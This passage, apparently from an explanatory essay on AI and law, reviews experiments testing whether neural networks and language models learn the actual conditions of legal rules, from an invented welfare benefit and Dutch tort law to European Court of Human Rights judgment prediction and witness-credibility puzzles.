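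The contribution rules have a much worse fault than that threshold, which *Arguments, rules and cases in law* calls the only blemish on the rules. They cover only two of the ten ways to miss exactly two years: years 2 and 4, and years 2 and 3. Three more rules apply only to people who have missed three particular years. A claimant who missed any of the other eight pairs and met the remaining conditions would wrongly receive the benefit. The one misclassified test claim came from such a claimant, a man of 84 who had missed years 1 and 3.

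The method therefore has the same weakness as accuracy as a measure. The expert helps only when the method gets a case wrong, and fail-many data contain too few revealing cases to keep prompting that help. The role of sex was missed for the same reason. Every man between 60 and 65 who was refused in the training data also failed some other condition, so rules that ignored sex could still classify every training case correctly.

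The expert's explanations also helped when the training data contained errors. Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that real benefit offices have an error rate of 20% or more. When they replaced the outcomes of 20% of the training cases with random ones, the program with explanations was 92.0% accurate on correctly decided claims, compared with 88.7% for plain CN2. They argue that explanations should be easy to obtain in law, where decisions usually come with at least a brief justification.

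Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2009), in *PADUA*, replaced the expert's explanations with a debate between two programs. Each program searches its own set of past cases for association rules. One proposes a rule that supports its side, and the other either objects that an additional fact makes the case an exception or offers a stronger rule for the opposite outcome. The first to run out of permitted moves loses. The three tested PADUA on a related invented benefit, a housing allowance for pensioners that has no hospital condition and requires contributions in three of the last five years.

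A third of the cases in each stock were wrongly decided, and each stock had a different systematic error. The debates nevertheless reached the correct outcome in 95.8% or 92.7% of cases, depending on which program argued for the claimant. The programs again had trouble with contributions. In one example, a man had paid in only two of the last five years, and the programs argued for 30 moves about individual years before wrongly granting his claim. When they had to settle whether he had paid enough contributions before deciding whether he qualified, they refused the claim after eight moves. But the programs could not discover for themselves that the separate years belonged to a single condition, so someone who knew the law had to tell them.

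## From the invented benefit to real law

In 1999 the legal scholar Dan Hunter reviewed the use of neural networks in law and judged most of it flawed, often because developers had trained their networks on unsuitable data. Hunter thought Bench-Capon's experiment had the soundest method, but denied that it was about legal neural networks at all. A program had generated both the training and test claims from rules that Bench-Capon had written, so the networks could at best simulate known rules.

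Verheij replied in his 2012 commentary that Hunter had missed the importance of the result. The patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules behind those decisions, whether a court or a program made them. But Verheij conceded that Bench-Capon's networks lacked much of what is typical of law. They did not develop as circumstances changed, and they could not incorporate a landmark precedent or weigh the values behind a decision. Bench-Capon spent much of the following years on programs that construct arguments from precedents and values, which led Verheij to suspect that he privately agreed.

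Hunter's objection would count for more if the networks had succeeded, because learning six fixed conditions would have been weak evidence that they could learn real law, which changes and leaves questions open. But they failed on conditions that were fixed and clearly stated, and open texture would hardly make failure less likely. Bench-Capon also ran experiments with blurred conditions, though he published no figures for them. These experiments do not fully answer Hunter, because a blurred threshold is still a rule fixed in advance, whereas in Hart's unforeseen cases nobody has yet made the rule.

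### What real claims look like

The networks could perform well while ignoring two conditions because most refused claims failed several at once. Bench-Capon doubted that this would be true of real claims. People tend to apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so he expected most unsuccessful claimants to narrowly fail one or two conditions. Real claims would then resemble fail-one data. He did not regard the argument as conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the conditions.

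Steging and colleagues took the opposite view in 2021. They called fail-many data the most realistic kind because, as with real-world data, the experimenter controls very little of the distribution.

Neither side had figures from a real benefits office. The case for fail-many data seems weaker, because data that no experimenter controls need not be random. Fail-many data routinely includes applicants like a ten-year-old who lives abroad, has £9,000 in savings and is not married to the patient. But self-selection among real applicants could also hide a condition completely. If only husbands and wives applied, the files would contain no claim refused for lack of a marriage, and a network could not learn from them that marriage matters. A developer who doesn't know the conditions cannot tell which kind of data the files contain.

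### Dutch tort law

Steging, Renooij and Verheij turned the dedicated test sets into a general method, which they later named Tailored Rationale Evaluation and Improvement (TREI). It has four steps:

1. Measure the model's performance in the usual way, and continue if it is good enough.
2. Use knowledge of the law to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rationale.
3. Run the model on these sets and compare its outputs with the correct ones.
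4. If the model has learned some part badly, retrain it on tailored training data, in which that part decides more of the outcomes.

Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time against known answers. The method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works for any kind of model.

In 2021 they applied the first three steps to articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, which state when someone must repair damage they have caused. Their version of the law has ten yes-or-no facts and five conditions:

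- Someone has suffered damage.
- The act caused the damage.
- The act is imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion.
- The act was unlawful: it broke an unwritten norm of proper conduct, or it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification.
- If the act broke a statutory duty, the purpose of that duty was to prevent such damage.

Ten yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and there is a duty to repair in 112 of them. Networks trained on 5,000 cases that covered all the possibilities were at least 99.5% accurate on every test. Steging and colleagues remark that a lookup table would do just as well, so they also trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. These networks scored 98.2% to 99.0% on ordinary test cases and 91.2% to 94.4% on the dedicated test set for imputability.

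A score of 91% to 94% is only 3.5 to 6.5 points above the 87.5% that a program would get by always answering "yes", because the act is imputable in 112 of the 128 test cases. Only the other 16 can show whether a network has learned the condition. For the network with three hidden layers, Steging and colleagues report an average output of 0.875 on these 16 cases and conclude that it wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of them.

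That figure does not quite fit the network's accuracy. Fourteen mistakes in the 16 cases would mean an accuracy of 89.1%, but the reported 91.45% implies about 11 mistakes, or 68% of the 16. The figures for unlawfulness are also inconsistent. An average output of 0.018 on the 56 lawful cases would mean one mistake and an accuracy of 99.4%, but the reported accuracy is 93.0%. Perhaps the outputs come from one run and the accuracies are averages over 50. Whether it made 14 mistakes or 11, a network that was right in 98% of ordinary cases usually held people liable when there was no ground for imputing the act to them.

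The training data may explain why. The reported coverage of 35.35% comes to 362 cases, which is exactly the 112 cases with a duty to repair plus 250 of the 912 without one. Of those 912, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training set would contain about four of them on average, compared with about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone. Training apparently also included every case with a duty to repair, so the networks' perfect results on those cases do not show that they could generalise.

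### The right to a fair trial

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied all four steps to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. They used a model of the law that other researchers had built with legal experts. In this model, a violation requires that five issues all be true. Each issue depends, directly or through intermediate steps, on some of 32 yes-or-no facts about the case, called factors.

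The judgments of the European Court of Human Rights are public, but a legal expert would have to read each one to record its factors. Steging and colleagues instead generated all their cases, combining factors at random and using the model of the law to determine each verdict.

They trained networks on 5,000 of these cases, half of them violations. They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled here from −100 to 100. A score of 0 is no better than chance, even if most cases have the same answer. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

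| Test set | Ordinary training data | Tailored training data |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The ordinary data resemble the fail-many data, since a case without a violation usually fails on several issues. Issue 1 depends on one factor, and issues 2 and 4 each need three factors together. If each factor is present half the time, the probability that a random case satisfies all three issues is 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/128. So a network could learn that issues 3 and 5 matter from at most about 20 of the 2,500 training cases without a violation. By the same calculation, a rule that ignored both issues would still score about 99.2 on the regular test.

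The networks nevertheless learned issues 3 and 5 fairly well. It probably helped that the data had no noise features or numerical thresholds. Training on tailored data, in which every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue, improved the weak scores without harming the others. With the welfare benefit, similar retraining had slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary claims.

Steging and colleagues then made the training data worse in three ways, while keeping the test cases free of errors:

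- **Size.** They varied the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases. More data improved both the regular scores and the scores for each issue. Tailored data gave better results throughout, and the advantage was greatest for small training sets.
- **Inconsistency.** They flipped a share of the factors and left the verdicts alone, so that some cases contradicted the law. On the regular test, tailored data were better as long as less than about 30% of the factors were wrong. With half of them wrong, the networks did no better than chance.
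- **Missing facts.** They replaced some of the zeros and ones with 0.5, for "unknown". Scores fell as more facts went missing, but tailored data kept their advantage until nothing was left to learn from.

They acknowledge that real data have other flaws. In old cases that courts would now decide differently, the error is an outdated verdict rather than randomly altered facts, and the facts missing from real files are often irrelevant. They also concede that when the law is known this completely, the model of the law is more accurate than any network trained on its output, and easier to explain. The fourth step is harder still for real judgments, because a researcher can't order a court to decide cases that depend on a single issue.

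### Puzzles for language models

Current language models learn from so much text that nobody can list the cases in it. But researchers can still test them on problems with known answers. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, generated puzzles about witnesses. The rule is to believe a witness unless there is testimony that the witness is lying. In one puzzle, Alice says the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say Alice is lying, and Dan says Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie, but nobody contradicts Bob, so the reader should not believe that the train is late.

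OpenAI's GPT-4o got this wrong. It followed the chain from Alice through Charlie to Dan, left Bob out of its conclusion and answered "yes". When the same statements came in reverse order, it answered correctly.

In simpler puzzles, each witness accuses the previous one of lying, and the answer is "yes" if the number of witnesses is odd and "no" if it is even. GPT-4o did well on odd numbers but poorly on even numbers from four upwards, apparently because it tended to believe the first witness, so many of its correct answers came more from this habit than from applying the rule.

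The seven models in the study are now old, and the most advanced of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, already did much better than the rest. It solved all 75 of the simpler puzzles it received and 91.6% of 262 branching puzzles, which were chosen because GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed them. The published scores imply that only 12 of these 262 had "yes" as the right answer, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 95.4%. All 22 of o1-preview's mistakes were wrong "yes" answers.

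Zhang and Gray (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, asked newer reasoning models to find the significant differences between a precedent and a new case, a task closer to legal practice. The models spotted differences with high accuracy. They scored 65% to 92% on working out how a difference bears on the argument, and only 11% to 34% on putting the whole analysis together.

### Predicting real judgments

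By 2020, researchers were training programs directly on the text of judgments. In *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, Bench-Capon discussed a program that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. Its only explanation was a list of influential words. For one topic under Article 6, the list included "January", "February" and "September". He recalled his 1993 finding that even much higher accuracy did not guarantee that a network had learned a complete set of correct rules.

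His wider objection was that machine learning learns from past decisions, while a judge who decides a hard case makes a rule for the future and may reinterpret the old cases. Past decisions can also be outdated, biased or wrong. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2004 that half of all decisions on one disability benefit were wrong. Bench-Capon noted the irony that such routine, high-volume decisions are the ones most likely to seem suitable for AI. He thought machine learning was better suited to tasks like finding the relevant documents among thousands, where a lawyer can check the results and some errors are tolerable.

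He also found it hard to imagine the machine learning of the time producing arguments about which rule a court should adopt. Language models now readily write legal arguments, so that part of his case is out of date. It is less clear whether their predictions rest on legally relevant grounds, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), Namazov, Koref and Habernal trained LEGAL-BERT, an older language model for legal text, to predict whether the Court had found a violation. The model reached an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Two techniques then extracted the passages that mattered most to its predictions in ten cases, and a legal expert read only these passages. In seven of the ten cases for one technique and nine for the other, the expert judged that the passages neither supported a violation nor were enough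 to establish one.

Many of the passages were fragments such as "sold the" or a piece of a date. The extraction techniques may be partly to blame, and several automatic tests gave conflicting results about which technique was better. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these explanations than against the model's rationale. Namazov and colleagues also found that an earlier dataset of the Court's cases had labelled 3,549 training cases as non-violations when only 652 of them were. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the Court had never ruled on whether there was a violation.

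*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) changed the input instead, which is closer to Bench-Capon's approach. The study covered 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal. Researchers rarely have the documents written before a decision, so they use the judgment, whose author already knew who had won. Even a summary of the facts may contain phrases that give away the result, such as "respondents failed to".

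Watson and colleagues had a language model flag such giveaway phrases among the 5,000 three-word sequences that their classifier used. It flagged 200. A classifier trained on these 200 alone predicted outcomes better than PhD students specialising in employment law, who saw the same summaries as the full models. But a classifier trained without the 200 phrases performed almost as well as the one trained on all 5,000.

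It is less certain what the classifier relied on after that. Some giveaway phrases probably remained, because two legal reviewers agreed with the language model's flags on only 67% and 53% of a small sample. Even a phrase that doesn't reveal the outcome can help predict it without being legally relevant.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined the written reasoning of a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave it the facts of recent cases on freedom of expression, and three law students compared its reasoning with the Court's in 22 of them. The Court asks in turn whether there was an interference, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 nearly always covered all four steps, even when the prompt did not mention them.

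GPT-5.4's predictions were right in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, one case below the best result. Instructions from a legal expert raised the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5 but did not improve the predictions. Thoroughness and correctness were almost unrelated (r = 0.08), though with so few cases the study could have missed a modest link. Some of the judgments may also have been in the model's training data. The written reasons may not be the ones that produced the predictions, since OpenAI does not disclose the model's internal reasoning.

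One case, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that withholding them was lawful, which the parties did not dispute, and found it proportionate because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. With the expert's instructions, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding of unlawfulness. Such a finding should have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model continued to the remaining steps, and it missed the difficulty of checking the pages.
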